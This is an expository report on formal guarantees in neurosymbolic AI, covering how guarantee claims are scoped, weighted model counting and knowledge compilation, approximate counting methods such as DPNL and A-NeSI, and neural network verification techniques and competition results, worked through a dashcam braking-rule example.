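# Formal guarantees in neurosymbolic AI: strength, scope, computational cost and reporting

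## What a guarantee about a neurosymbolic system says

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from data, with explicit symbols such as logical rules, programs, graphs or formal proofs. Neural networks handle raw input such as camera images well, but nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do with a new image. A person can read a logical rule and a computer can check it mechanically, but a rule about red lights is useless until something finds the red light in the image. Researchers have worked on combining the two since at least the 1990s, and one reason they give is that the combination can offer formal guarantees, meaning mathematical assurance that a system meets a stated requirement. Two systems with formal guarantees can have very little in common, since one guarantee may cover a single photograph and another every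 output that a program will ever produce.

The field has no agreed definition of its own subject. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, propose one with two ingredients, a logic and a belief function. The belief function gives a weight to each possible way of making the symbols true or false, and a neural network usually supplies the weights. For a finite number of true-or-false symbols, inference is then a sum over all those ways ω:

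F(φ) = Σ_ω l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)

Here l is 1 if ω satisfies the formula φ and 0 if it does not, and b is the belief weight. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, counts a system as neurosymbolic only if its symbols have defined operations and those operations constrain, check or take part in training or inference. Document retrieval, tool calls and reasoning written in ordinary language do not qualify unless they produce something, such as a query or a program, that a defined procedure then runs or checks. This report uses a similar working definition, in which a neurosymbolic system couples a neural network to explicit symbols that a defined procedure executes or checks.

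### The driving rule

One small example can carry most of the vocabulary. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, take two neural networks that read the same dashcam image. An object detector outputs a probability for "red light" and another for "car in front". An action selector outputs probabilities for "brake" and "accelerate". On top of these four symbols sits a rule in two parts:

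red light ∨ car in front ⇒ brake

accelerate ⇔ ¬brake

The rule requires the vehicle to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to accelerate exactly when it does not brake. Four true-or-false symbols allow 16 combinations, and five of them obey the rule. The vehicle brakes in four of these, which cover every possible road situation, and accelerates in the fifth, where there is no red light or car in front. A reasoning component adds up the probabilities of the five combinations, an operation called weighted model counting, to get the probability that the rule holds for the image.

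The rule relates the networks' outputs to each other. If the detector misses a red light and the action selector chooses to accelerate, the symbols are "no red light, no car, accelerate, do not brake". This is one of the five permitted combinations, so the vehicle drives through the red light without violating its specification. A proof that the system obeys the rule covers only these four symbols, and does not establish that they match what is happening on the road.

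### A sentence with slots

It helps to write every guarantee in the same form:

*For all inputs in set X, component C satisfies property P, given assumptions A, with certainty S.*

The last slot holds the strength of the guarantee. The other four make up its scope, and a checklist for reporting scope needs a part for each. Here is the sentence filled in twice for the driving example. The narrow version follows the kind of certificate that Manginas and colleagues compute, and the broad version is the kind of claim a car maker or regulator would want.

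| Slot | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| X, inputs | Every image that differs from one stored dashcam frame by at most 0.00001 in each pixel value | Every image that the cameras of a whole fleet will record in ordinary traffic |
| C, component | The two networks plus the circuit that computes the rule's probability | The whole vehicle, from camera to brakes |
| P, property | The computed probability that the rule holds stays above 0.5 | The vehicle brakes whenever there is a red light or a car in front |
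| A, assumptions | The networks compute with exact real numbers | Roads, weather and cameras resemble those of the test drives |
| S, certainty | Proof | A rate measured on test drives |

Neither sentence implies the other. The proof does not cover the next frame of the same video, which will differ from the stored one by far more than 0.00001 per pixel. The fleet's record, however good, does not rule out a failure on the stored frame.

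The slot that authors most easily leave blank is A. In the standard formulation, which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, also start from, the task is to prove

∀x ∈ D: f(x) ≥ 0, where D = {x : ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε}

for a network f, a given input x* and a small distance ε. (They rewrite f so that its outputs are the margins by which the original answer beats each alternative, hence the zero.) X, C and P are all there. The unstated assumption is that f computes with real numbers, whereas real hardware rounds. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and a proof about the idealised f does not automatically carry over to the program that runs in the car.

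Writing down the assumptions is useful. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that a perception component report not only a label such as "pedestrian" but also the supporting evidence, an uncertainty estimate, where and when the label is valid, and the operating conditions under which the prediction should be reliable. The paper states explicitly that such interface specifications are not guarantees in themselves. They supply the contents of slot A, but someone still has to show that those contents are true.

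### Sound, complete and relaxed

A verifier is a program that tries to prove sentences of this kind, and for a given input it answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "true". It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "true" or "false". *FAME* (2026) describes soundness as having no false positives and completeness as having no false negatives. The two properties are independent, so a verifier that answers "unknown" to every input is sound even though it is useless.

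Some authors use a weaker definition of completeness. Szász and colleagues require only that the verifier return "true" whenever the property holds. A search for counterexamples that returns "true" when it finds none is complete by this definition, but it is unsound because it may miss a counterexample.

Most verifiers that handle networks of realistic size give up completeness by using a relaxation, which replaces the original problem with an easier one that contains every behaviour of the original. If no behaviour in the easier problem breaks the property, none in the original does either. The simplest relaxation tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. For example, if the probability of "brake" lies between 0.6 and 0.9 over all permitted changes to an image, then the probability of "accelerate" lies between 0.1 and 0.4, because the action selector's two probabilities always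 sum to 1. Adding the limits of these two ranges puts the sum between 0.7 and 1.3. This proves that the sum always exceeds 0.5, but it can't prove that the sum always exceeds 0.9, which is also true, because the method doesn't track that one probability falls as the other rises.

Relaxation is safe because a relaxed verifier can raise false alarms but cannot miss a real violation. If it returns "true", the specification holds. If it reports a violation, the counterexample may still satisfy the specification when run through the real network, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) points out. Loose limits do not harm soundness, but they can make the result uninformative, and *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) notes that for larger models the limits often become too loose to use.

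The advantage of a relaxed verifier over a complete one is speed. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares the two for networks built from ReLU units, which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If one pass through the network takes on the order of M operations, a relaxed verifier makes a fixed number K of passes and finishes in time proportional to K·M. A complete verifier of the usual design has to consider both cases for each unit whose input could be positive or negative, so s such units can produce up to 2^s cases, or about a billion when s is 30. The paper presents this exponential growth as a theorem about every complete verifier. Such a theorem would settle the open question of whether P equals NP, so it is safer to read it as a statement about verifiers that work by splitting cases.

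### Strength is one thing, scope another

The certainty slot can hold four kinds of entry, here in descending order.

1. A proof that the property holds in every covered case.
2. A certified probability bound, for example a proof that the rule's probability lies between two stated numbers. The bound is as rigorous as any proof, but the event it describes may still fail to occur, and the numbers inherit whatever is wrong with the network's own probabilities.
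3. A statistical statement with a confidence level. If 3,000 independently drawn frames show no violation, the true violation rate is below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, for frames drawn in the same way.
4. A measured rate and nothing more. The object detector of Manginas and colleagues reached an accuracy of 97.2 per cent on its test images.

This list ranks guarantees only by the last slot of the sentence, not by usefulness. A proof can cover a single image, while a measured rate can cover a whole fleet, so which deserves more weight depends on the decision.

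Published figures often mix the levels. Manginas and colleagues report that their driving system was robust on 96.82 per cent of test images for pixel changes of up to 0.00001. They tested on a fifth of the 3,143 frames they had kept from dashcam videos, so the figure represents roughly 600 separate proofs, each about the immediate neighbourhood of one frame. The percentage itself, called certified robustness, is a measured rate, at the bottom of the list. It measures how often the proof attempt succeeded on this test set. When they allowed changes a hundred times larger, certified robustness fell to zero. Because their verifier is a relaxed one, this shows only that it could no longer prove any image robust, and the true share of robust images could be anything from zero up.

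The choice of frames also limits what the percentage can show about driving, although it doesn't weaken any of the individual proofs. The researchers kept only frames that already fitted the rule, in which the car was moving with the road clear, or had stopped behind another car or at a red light. The data therefore exclude frames in which the car had stopped for a pedestrian, with no red light and no car ahead.

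When a full proof is out of reach, people settle for a weaker guarantee. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper from a workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, list three fallbacks: probability bounds, certification of individual components, and guarantees that hold only within specified operating conditions. In terms of the sentence above, the first weakens the guarantee at S, the second at C, and the third at X or A. A guarantee for the object detector alone may be of little help if the fault lies in how the action selector uses the image. Marra and colleagues describe it as an open problem to determine when guarantees for the components amount to one for the whole system.

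### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

Marra and colleagues also distinguish between encouraging a system to follow a rule and enforcing the rule, which matters for many claims about "built-in" rules. A developer can encourage compliance by adding a penalty to the training objective each time the networks' outputs break the driving rule. Training balances that penalty against the rest of the objective, such as accuracy on the labelled frames, and may accept some violations in exchange for improvements elsewhere. Even a network that never broke the rule in training can break it on the next image. Enforcement requires an explicit layer that checks each proposed action at the time of use and restricts, repairs or rejects it if it breaks the rule. In the driving example, this layer would replace "accelerate" with "brake" whenever the detector's output for "red light" passed some threshold.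 The guarantee covers every image, including those not seen in training, but only relative to the detector's output. A related distinction is between testing a model once, before release, and checking its output each time it runs.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer scale. It places AI systems along four dimensions: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The assurance dimension has five positions. The first is networks that require external validation because they were trained without any imposed requirement. The second is relaxed constraints, where developers translate the rule into a smooth formula so that training can reduce violations gradually. They often use fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth. (This differs from the relaxation used in a verifier and does not provide soundness.) The third is mixed constraint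 handling, and the fourth is ex post verification, done after training. The fifth is networks verified by design, which have the requirement built into their architecture.

The scale works well as a description of where in a system's life the requirement enters, but less well as a ranking of guarantees. In the middle, Chiatti and colleagues place output layers that enforce a constraint on every input by giving zero probability to any combination that may violate it. Verification after training sits further along the scale, yet it may prove a property only for inputs close to one image. The label "verified by design" also does not specify which property is guaranteed. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes mathematical proofs in the language Lean, and Lean's checker guarantees that an accepted proof is correct. The rules built into the same company's AlphaGo prevent illegal moves but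 do not guarantee a win. Chiatti and colleagues describe their own treatment as only qualitative and ask for formal definitions and concrete metrics.

### Where the computation is spent

When a method needs computation matters as much as how much it needs. Some methods do most of the computation once, before use. Manginas and colleagues translate the driving rule into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, then reuse it for every image. Other methods compute at every training step, because a system that learns through its rules has to evaluate them again for each batch of examples, thousands of times over. Computation may also be needed for each query the finished system answers, or for each input that is certified. On the driving task, the verifier took about 0.09 seconds per image, whatever the size of the permitted change. A method that needs little computation at one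 of these stages can need a prohibitive amount at another. Marra and colleagues observe that training can often use approximate signals that take little computation, whereas certification at the time of use may need stronger guarantees and therefore much more computation.

In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in all cases, and the time known methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

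#P is the corresponding class of counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are, and a problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as all of those. Anyone who can count the solutions also knows whether there is one, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as anything in NP, and in practice usually harder.

In the driving example, finding the worst image within a small distance of a given one is NP-hard, and computing the probability of a logical formula from the probabilities of its symbols is #P-hard. Verifying the combined system exactly requires a search with a #P-hard count for each candidate, and Manginas and colleagues show that passing exact bounds through the symbolic part belongs to this still harder class, NP^#P. Translating the rule into a circuit beforehand removes the counting from the search. This leaves one #P-hard problem at the start and one NP-hard problem per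 image, which relaxation reduces to a fraction of a second. The translation is trivial for a rule with four symbols, but for larger rule sets the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula, and the time needed to build it or the memory needed to store it can determine whether an exact answer is feasible.

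## Exact and approximate reasoning over predicted symbols

Weighted model counting, which turned the networks' outputs into a probability for the driving rule, is the basis of a family of neurosymbolic systems. Later systems in this family followed the design of DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018. The programmer writes ordinary logical rules, and a neural network supplies the probabilities of some of the facts in them. When a user queries the program, DeepProbLog collects every way of deriving the answer into one logical formula, called the answer's provenance, and computes the probability that this formula is true.

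The usual test problem is adding handwritten digits. A network takes two images and outputs ten probabilities for each, one per digit. The probability that the digits add up to 3 is the sum of four products, for 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. The training examples give only the total, not the individual digits. The network can still learn from them because the training procedure can calculate how a small change in each of the twenty outputs would alter the probability of the correct total, and adjust the network to raise that probability.

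For true-or-false symbols, the general formula is

WMC(φ) = Σ_{ω ⊨ φ} Π_{v true in ω} p(v) · Π_{v false in ω} (1 − p(v))

The sum is over the models of φ, the assignments ω that satisfy it, and p(v) is the network's probability for the symbol v. De Smet and De Raedt define neurosymbolic AI using a more general sum. This one is the special case in which the belief function multiplies the symbols' probabilities as if they were independent.

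Computing the weighted count is #P-hard. If every p(v) is ½, each assignment to n symbols weighs 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the weighted count (5/16 for the driving rule) by 2ⁿ gives the number of models. A program that computed weighted counts quickly would therefore solve every counting problem in #P quickly.

Estimating the probability to within, say, 10 per cent of its true value is still NP-hard in the worst case, because the estimate is zero exactly when the formula has no model. *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT*, a 2014 paper on approximate counting, describes a polynomial-time algorithm as unlikely even for the approximate problem. Estimating the probability to within a fixed absolute error is much easier. If a program draws about 18,500 random assignments according to the network's probabilities, the share that satisfies the formula lies within 0.01 of the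 true probability with 95 per cent confidence, however many symbols there are. That is accurate enough to compare a probability with 0.5, but useless for training on an eight-digit sum, because an untrained network gives such a sum a probability of around one in a hundred million.

### Compiling the rule into a circuit

It is tempting to multiply for every AND and add for every OR, but this goes wrong unless the formula has the right shape. Take "red light ∨ car in front" with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8. Adding them gives 1.4, because the case in which both are true counts twice. The equivalent formula "red light ∨ (¬red light ∧ car in front)" gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, which is correct. Knowledge compilation does this rewriting systematically:

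1. Write the rule with AND, OR and negation only, and apply negation only to single symbols.
2. Rewrite it so that the branches of every OR exclude each other and the inputs of every AND have no symbol in common. The first property makes addition valid and the second makes multiplication valid.
3. Replace each OR with addition, each AND with multiplication and each negated symbol with 1 − p(v).
4. For each new image, insert the network's probabilities and work through the circuit from the symbols up to the final result.

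For the driving rule, the second step can produce

(brake ∧ ¬accelerate) ∨ (accelerate ∧ ¬brake ∧ ¬red light ∧ ¬car in front)

The first branch stands for the four permitted combinations in which the vehicle brakes, and the second for the one in which it accelerates.

Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) state in *KLay* that evaluating a finished circuit takes time proportional to its size, while the rewriting in step 2 is #P-hard. A compiler typically makes branches mutually exclusive by splitting on a symbol, which is true in one branch and false in the other. Each further split can double the number of branches, and the circuit stays small only if many of them can share parts. In the worst case they can't, and the circuit becomes exponentially larger than its formula.

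### One rule, two probabilities

Manginas and colleagues illustrate the calculation with probabilities of 0.3 for "accelerate", 0.6 for "red light", 0.7 for "brake" and 0.8 for "car in front". If the four symbols are independent, the circuit above gives

0.7 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.49 + 0.0072 = 0.4972

But the action selector makes a single choice between two actions. If "brake" and "accelerate" are the two outcomes of that choice, "brake" already implies "not accelerate" and there is no need to multiply by the probability of both:

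0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.7 + 0.024 = 0.724

With a threshold of 0.5, the unperturbed image fails under the first encoding and passes comfortably under the second. The paper by Manginas and colleagues provides the basis for both. Its general formula treats all symbols as independent, while its simplified circuit for the driving rule gives 0.724. This value is correct for an action selector whose two probabilities sum to 1.

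The two results differ because independence assigns a probability of 0.21 to braking and accelerating at the same time and another 0.21 to doing neither. These cases cannot occur, and both break the second part of the rule. When the action is a single choice, the second part is true by construction, so 0.724 is the probability that the first part holds. If b is the probability of braking and q the probability that the road is clear, the results differ by b(1 − b)(1 + q). This difference reaches 0.5 when the network is undecided between the actions and certain that the road is clear, and falls below 0.02 once b exceeds 0.99. The encoding therefore matters most for images on which the action selector is unsure, which is where a guarantee would be most useful. The encoding belongs in the statement of scope, next to the rule.

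Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) warn in *DPNL* against encoding either-or choices as independent facts. DeepProbLog has a special construct to avoid this, but it adds auxiliary symbols and rules, which can make the formula to compile substantially larger.

The second calculation still assumes that the red light, the car in front and the chosen action are independent given the image, but the verdict here does not depend on that assumption. The rule's probability is 0.7 plus the probability of accelerating on a clear road, which cannot exceed 0.2 because "car in front" has probability 0.8. So the result must lie between 0.7 and 0.9 however the symbols depend on each other. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a modelling choice. DeepProbLog starts from independent random choices, but its rules can make two symbols depend on the same choice.

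The figure 0.724 is the chance that the car obeys the rule if it chooses its action at random with the network's probabilities. A car that always takes the more probable action brakes on this image, so it certainly obeys the rule.

### Stopping early with certified bounds

When an exact count takes too long, a program can compute bounds on the formula's probability as it searches through the assignments. The lower bound starts at 0 and the upper bound at 1. Whenever the program finds a group of assignments that all satisfy the formula, it adds their probability to the lower bound, and whenever it finds a group in which none do, it subtracts their probability from the upper bound. The true probability always lies between the two bounds, so the user can stop the program at any time.

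On the driving example, with the action as a single choice, the search goes like this:

| Case examined | Probability | Outcome | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.7 | Rule holds | 0.7 to 1 |
| Accelerate, red light | 0.18 | Rule broken | 0.7 to 0.82 |
| Accelerate, no red light, car in front | 0.096 | Rule broken | 0.7 to 0.724 |
| Accelerate, clear road | 0.024 | Rule holds | 0.724 to 0.724 |

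A user who only wants to know whether the probability exceeds 0.5 can stop after the first row. The order of the cases matters a lot here, because a search that began with the clear road would have started with a lower bound of 0.024.

In *Anytime Weighted Model Counting with Approximation Guarantees for Probabilistic Inference*, Dubray, Schaus and Nijssen (2024) built a solver around this observation. It tries the most probable value of each variable first and allows more departures from these choices in each successive round. The three authors also prove that if the upper bound is at most (1 + ε)² times the lower bound, the square root of their product estimates the true value to within a factor of 1 + ε. The bounds in the second row of the table give an estimate of 0.758, with an ε of about 0.08.

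The researchers tested the solver on 2,749 queries about Bayesian networks, which are graphs of dependent random variables, and on a second set about power grids, where each connection fails with probability 0.125 and the question is whether two points remain connected. Within 100 seconds, the lower bound had reached on average more than 90 per cent of the true probability, and the upper bound had ruled out a similar share of the probability that the query was false. For the power grids, this average covers only queries that at least one solver could finish exactly, which were mostly the easier ones. When asked for exact answers, the solver finished fewer queries than an ordinary depth-first search because its repeated rounds redo some of the same work.

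Bounds of this kind are a stronger guarantee than those of most approximate counters, which rely on random sampling. The widely used ApproxMC returns a result within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability 1 − δ. Dubray and colleagues ran it with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which allows an error of a factor of 1.8 and, one time in five, a larger one. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, note that even this guarantee depends on careful theoretical work behind the program, and they supply formal certification for it. Sampling methods are still getting faster. Pote, Meel and Yang (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting*, introduce a version for coarse estimates that keeps ApproxMC's guarantee with a fourteenth of the calls to a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether a formula has any model. It ran about twice as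 fast as ApproxMC and solved 271 more of 2,247 test problems.

### Searching without compiling

Dubray and colleagues worked on general probability queries, with no neural network to train. Valentin and colleagues apply the same kind of search to neurosymbolic learning. Their algorithm, DPNL, doesn't need the provenance formula that DeepProbLog has to build and compile. It fixes the symbols one at a time and, after each step, calls an oracle, a procedure that returns one of three results: every completion of the partial assignment gives the desired answer, none does, or neither has been established. DPNL fixes another symbol only in the third case.

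Suppose we want to know whether a route exists between two points in a network whose links are uncertain. The oracle can accept as soon as the links fixed so far form a route, and reject as soon as no route would exist even if all the undecided links worked. In either case, DPNL does not have to check the remaining combinations.

Valentin and colleagues prove that DPNL always terminates with the exact probability, provided that the oracle is never wrong when it accepts or rejects and always decides once every symbol is fixed. An oracle that often can't decide before then slows the search but doesn't make the result wrong. They describe several ways to build an oracle, including running the program on the partial assignment, calling a logic solver, and writing a special-purpose procedure by hand. A hand-written oracle can be much faster, but the guarantee then depends on the procedure being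 correct.

ApproxDPNL uses the same search with the running bounds described above, and stops either when the bounds are close enough (the "error budget" version) or when time is up (the "anytime" version). The table shows results for adding two numbers of N handwritten digits each, on a workstation without a graphics processor. Each cell gives the average reasoning time per training example and the accuracy on test sums. A-NeSI replaces the calculation with a trained network.

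| Method | Result it computes | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL | Exact probability | 0.030 s, 91.0% | 0.48 s, 87.4% | 6.1 s, 83.2% | Timed out |
| ApproxDPNL, error budget | Certified bounds | 0.006 s, 90.6% | 0.043 s, 87.3% | 0.67 s, 82.2% | Timed out |
| ApproxDPNL, anytime | Certified bounds | 0.006 s, 91.2% | 0.027 s, 86.4% | 0.27 s, 82.7% | 1.9 s, 72.3% |
| DeepProbLog | Exact probability | 0.48 s, 91.0% | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
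| A-NeSI, "explain" variant | Estimate without bounds | 0.021 s, 89.5% | 0.022 s, 77.1% | 0.027 s, 65.8% | 0.035 s, 70.2% |

DPNL is sixteen times faster than DeepProbLog on two-digit numbers and finishes at two number sizes where DeepProbLog cannot. Its running time still grows exponentially, by a factor of 13 to 16 with each additional digit. At that rate, an eight-digit example would take at least two days. The anytime version of DPNL completed training at eight digits, but its accuracy varied much more between runs than A-NeSI's, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points against 3.

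The certified bounds in these experiments were also very loose. The error budgets were 0.5 for two digits and 0.4 for three and four. A relative error of 0.4 lets the upper bound be almost twice the lower one. An absolute error of 0.5 would be no restriction, since every probability lies within 0.5 of one half. Accuracy after training still stayed close to that of exact reasoning until the budget reached about 0.6 for two digits, 0.5 for three or 0.4 for four, and collapsed beyond that. Certifying a finished system would require far tighter bounds, and the times in the table don't show how long those would take to compute.

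Visual Sudoku, where the system looks at a grid of handwritten digits and decides whether it is a valid solution, shows a similar pattern. For 4 × 4 grids, exact DPNL reached 91 per cent accuracy in about 45 minutes per run, and the anytime version reached 89 per cent in five minutes. The anytime version's accuracy depended heavily on the time limit per grid, rising from 53 per cent at 0.06 seconds, hardly better than guessing, to 88 per cent at 0.08 seconds. For 9 × 9 grids, which have 10⁸¹ possible readings, exact reasoning timed out. The anytime version reached 76 per cent, with a digit classifier trained in advance and up to 200 seconds for each test grid. These accuracies are empirical and don't measure how wide the bounds were when time ran out. Even bounds of 0 and 1, which are uninformative, would be certified.

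Accuracy is a poor test of a reasoning method. On a task of identifying plants from their leaves, with only 120 combinations of features, DPNL scored 81 per cent, an exact configuration of Scallop scored 77 per cent, and DeepProbLog scored 43 per cent. All three compute the same probability exactly, so the gap must come from something else, such as the training settings or how the task was programmed.

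### Sampled and learned approximations

Other methods don't seek certified bounds on each answer. The simplest keeps only a few derivations of an answer. Scallop, for example, can keep the k most probable. When the question is whether the vehicle has to brake, k = 1 would keep only the derivation from the car in front and give a probability of 0.8, while the exact answer is 0.92. The user chooses k, but the error depends on how probable the discarded derivations were, which the method doesn't track.

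*Explain, Agree, Learn* (Verreet, De Smet and colleagues, 2024) introduces EXAL, a method that draws a random sample of explanations instead. For a total of 3, an explanation might be "first digit 1, second digit 2". The method then weights each sampled explanation by how well it agrees with the network's current probabilities, and trains the network on the result. EXAL has a formal guarantee, because Verreet and colleagues prove a bound that relates their training objective to the true probability and tightens as the sample grows. Users have to find out by experiment how tight the bound is for a sample of practical size.

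*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) suggests that the error matters even when the goal is only to train a network. In its experiments, existing biased approximations had trouble training networks even on problems small enough to solve exactly. The paper proposes WeightME, which samples models of the formula to produce an unbiased estimate of the training gradient with a probabilistic guarantee. The number of calls to a satisfiability solver grows only logarithmically, but each call may require solving an NP-hard problem.

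*A-NeSI* (2022) replaces the calculation with learned predictions. It trains one neural network to predict the result of weighted model counting and a second to predict which symbol values explain a given answer, using examples generated by running the symbolic program. A query then takes one pass through a network, so *A-NeSI*'s times in the table hardly change with the number of digits, and the paper reports nearly linear growth up to 15 digits. Its accuracy in the table is lower because it was trained for only one pass over the data. With 100 passes, *A-NeSI* reports 92.6 per cent on four-digit sums.

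A-NeSI does not certify the error in the probability it computes, so users have to measure that error on their own problem. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a thesis that includes the method, gives two reasons for caution. Training requires a prior, an assumption about which probabilities the perception network is likely to output, and nobody had yet studied the method's accuracy on common weighted model counting problems. If the perception network later outputs probabilities unlike those the prior favoured, the approximation may well get worse. An extension of A-NeSI guarantees that answers do not contradict the background rules, but the probability attached to an answer may still be wrong.

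### Faster hardware and the claim that exact methods cannot scale

KLay, a method by Maene and colleagues, speeds up the evaluation of compiled circuits without changing the mathematics. Graphics processors are fast when they can perform the same operation on many numbers at once, but a compiled circuit is an irregular network of small additions and multiplications. Earlier researchers had found that such circuits ran faster on ordinary processors and concluded that they were too irregular for graphics processors. KLay merges duplicate parts of the circuit and sorts the operations into layers. Each layer contains only additions or only multiplications and depends only on the layer before it, so a graphics processor can compute it in a single parallel step.

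Maene and colleagues report that KLay evaluates circuits several orders of magnitude faster than earlier software. It still computes the exact probability, apart from rounding, so the guarantee is unchanged. But KLay starts from a finished circuit, so it can't help when a formula's circuit is too large to build. If each new symbol doubles the size of the circuit, a thousandfold speed-up allows about ten more symbols in the same running time.

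Marra and colleagues reject as a misconception the view, common among critics, that the hardness results mean probabilistic circuits, and neurosymbolic methods generally, cannot scale. (Genevès is an author of both their paper and DPNL.) They argue that whether a method scales depends on the representation, the question asked, the structure of the problem and the accuracy required. They concede that exact inference can remain intractable and that approximation can weaken guarantees, but they object to judging the whole field by this. Their main example of success is protein design, where training handles several thousand interacting amino acids at once. The training replaces the probability of the whole protein with many local probabilities, so the example is evidence that training can scale, but not that computing exact probabilities can.

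The digit sums support their point about structure better than the timeouts in the table suggest. People add long numbers column by column, and only a carry of 0 or 1 passes from one column to the next. A program that works the same way considers at most 20 combinations of carry and digits per column, so it can compute the exact probability of an eight-digit sum from about 160 terms, even though the images can be read in 10¹⁶ ways.

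## Verifying a neural network together with its reasoner

The circuit for the driving rule turns one set of network outputs into one probability. A small change to the image can change all four outputs, so a guarantee for the neighbourhood of an image has to cover every set of outputs the networks could produce there. A verifier has to bound those outputs and then carry the bounds through the rule. Most of the techniques come from work on networks with no rule attached, and a very small network is enough to show how they differ.

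### Solvers, intervals and branch and bound

For a classifier, the usual property is local robustness: no input within a distance ε of a given one receives a different answer.

An example network has one input x, the change in brightness of one pixel, which is between −1 and 1. Two ReLU units compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The output y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ is the score for "brake" minus the score for "accelerate". Since h₁ + h₂ = |x|, which is at most 1, y is always at least 0.5 and the decision is always "brake".

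A solver-based verifier searches for a counterexample, here an x with y ≤ 0. It writes the network as linear equations plus a condition that each ReLU unit either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed a choice for every unit, only a linear problem remains, which standard software solves quickly. For x ≥ 0 the margin is 1.5 − x, and for x ≤ 0 it is 1.5 + x. Neither reaches zero, so there is no counterexample and the property holds. Apart from rounding errors, this search is sound and complete, but the number of cases can double with each unit. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear problems, to make these choices only when necessary. Marabou is its successor. Other verifiers encode each choice as a variable that is 0 or 1 and use a general optimiser to search.

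Interval bound propagation applies the simplest relaxation, a lower and an upper limit for each number, layer by layer. If a layer computes z = Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, the limits for z are

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The lower limit combines positive weights with the lowest inputs and negative weights with the highest inputs. A ReLU then maps the range [l′, u′] to [max(0, l′), max(0, u′)].

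In the small network, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so the computed margin lies between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are too loose to prove that the network brakes. The margin could reach −0.5 only if h₁ and h₂ were both 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Linear bound propagation avoids this particular error by using linear functions of the input as limits. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.5.

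Branch and bound falls between relaxation and exhaustive search. The verifier tries a relaxation first and, if that fails, splits the problem into smaller problems and tries again on each. Splitting the example at x = 0 fixes h₂ at 0 on one side and h₁ at 0 on the other, and even plain intervals then prove a margin of at least 0.5 on both sides. For ReLU networks, a verifier that keeps splitting will eventually settle every case, but in practice it stops at a time limit and returns "unknown" if it has not finished.

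### What current verifiers can handle

The historical test for these methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and five outputs. Ten properties, four of them checked on all 45 networks, give 186 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, recall that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each problem had a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all 186, and one of them, PyRAT, typically took one or two seconds per problem. Graphics processors account for some of the progress, but nnenum solved 183 without one.

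The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on some of them. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound. (The time limits for VGG16 and the power grid are averages.)

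| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 4,000 to 680,000 | 600 s | 69 | 62 | 6 | 98.6% |
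| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

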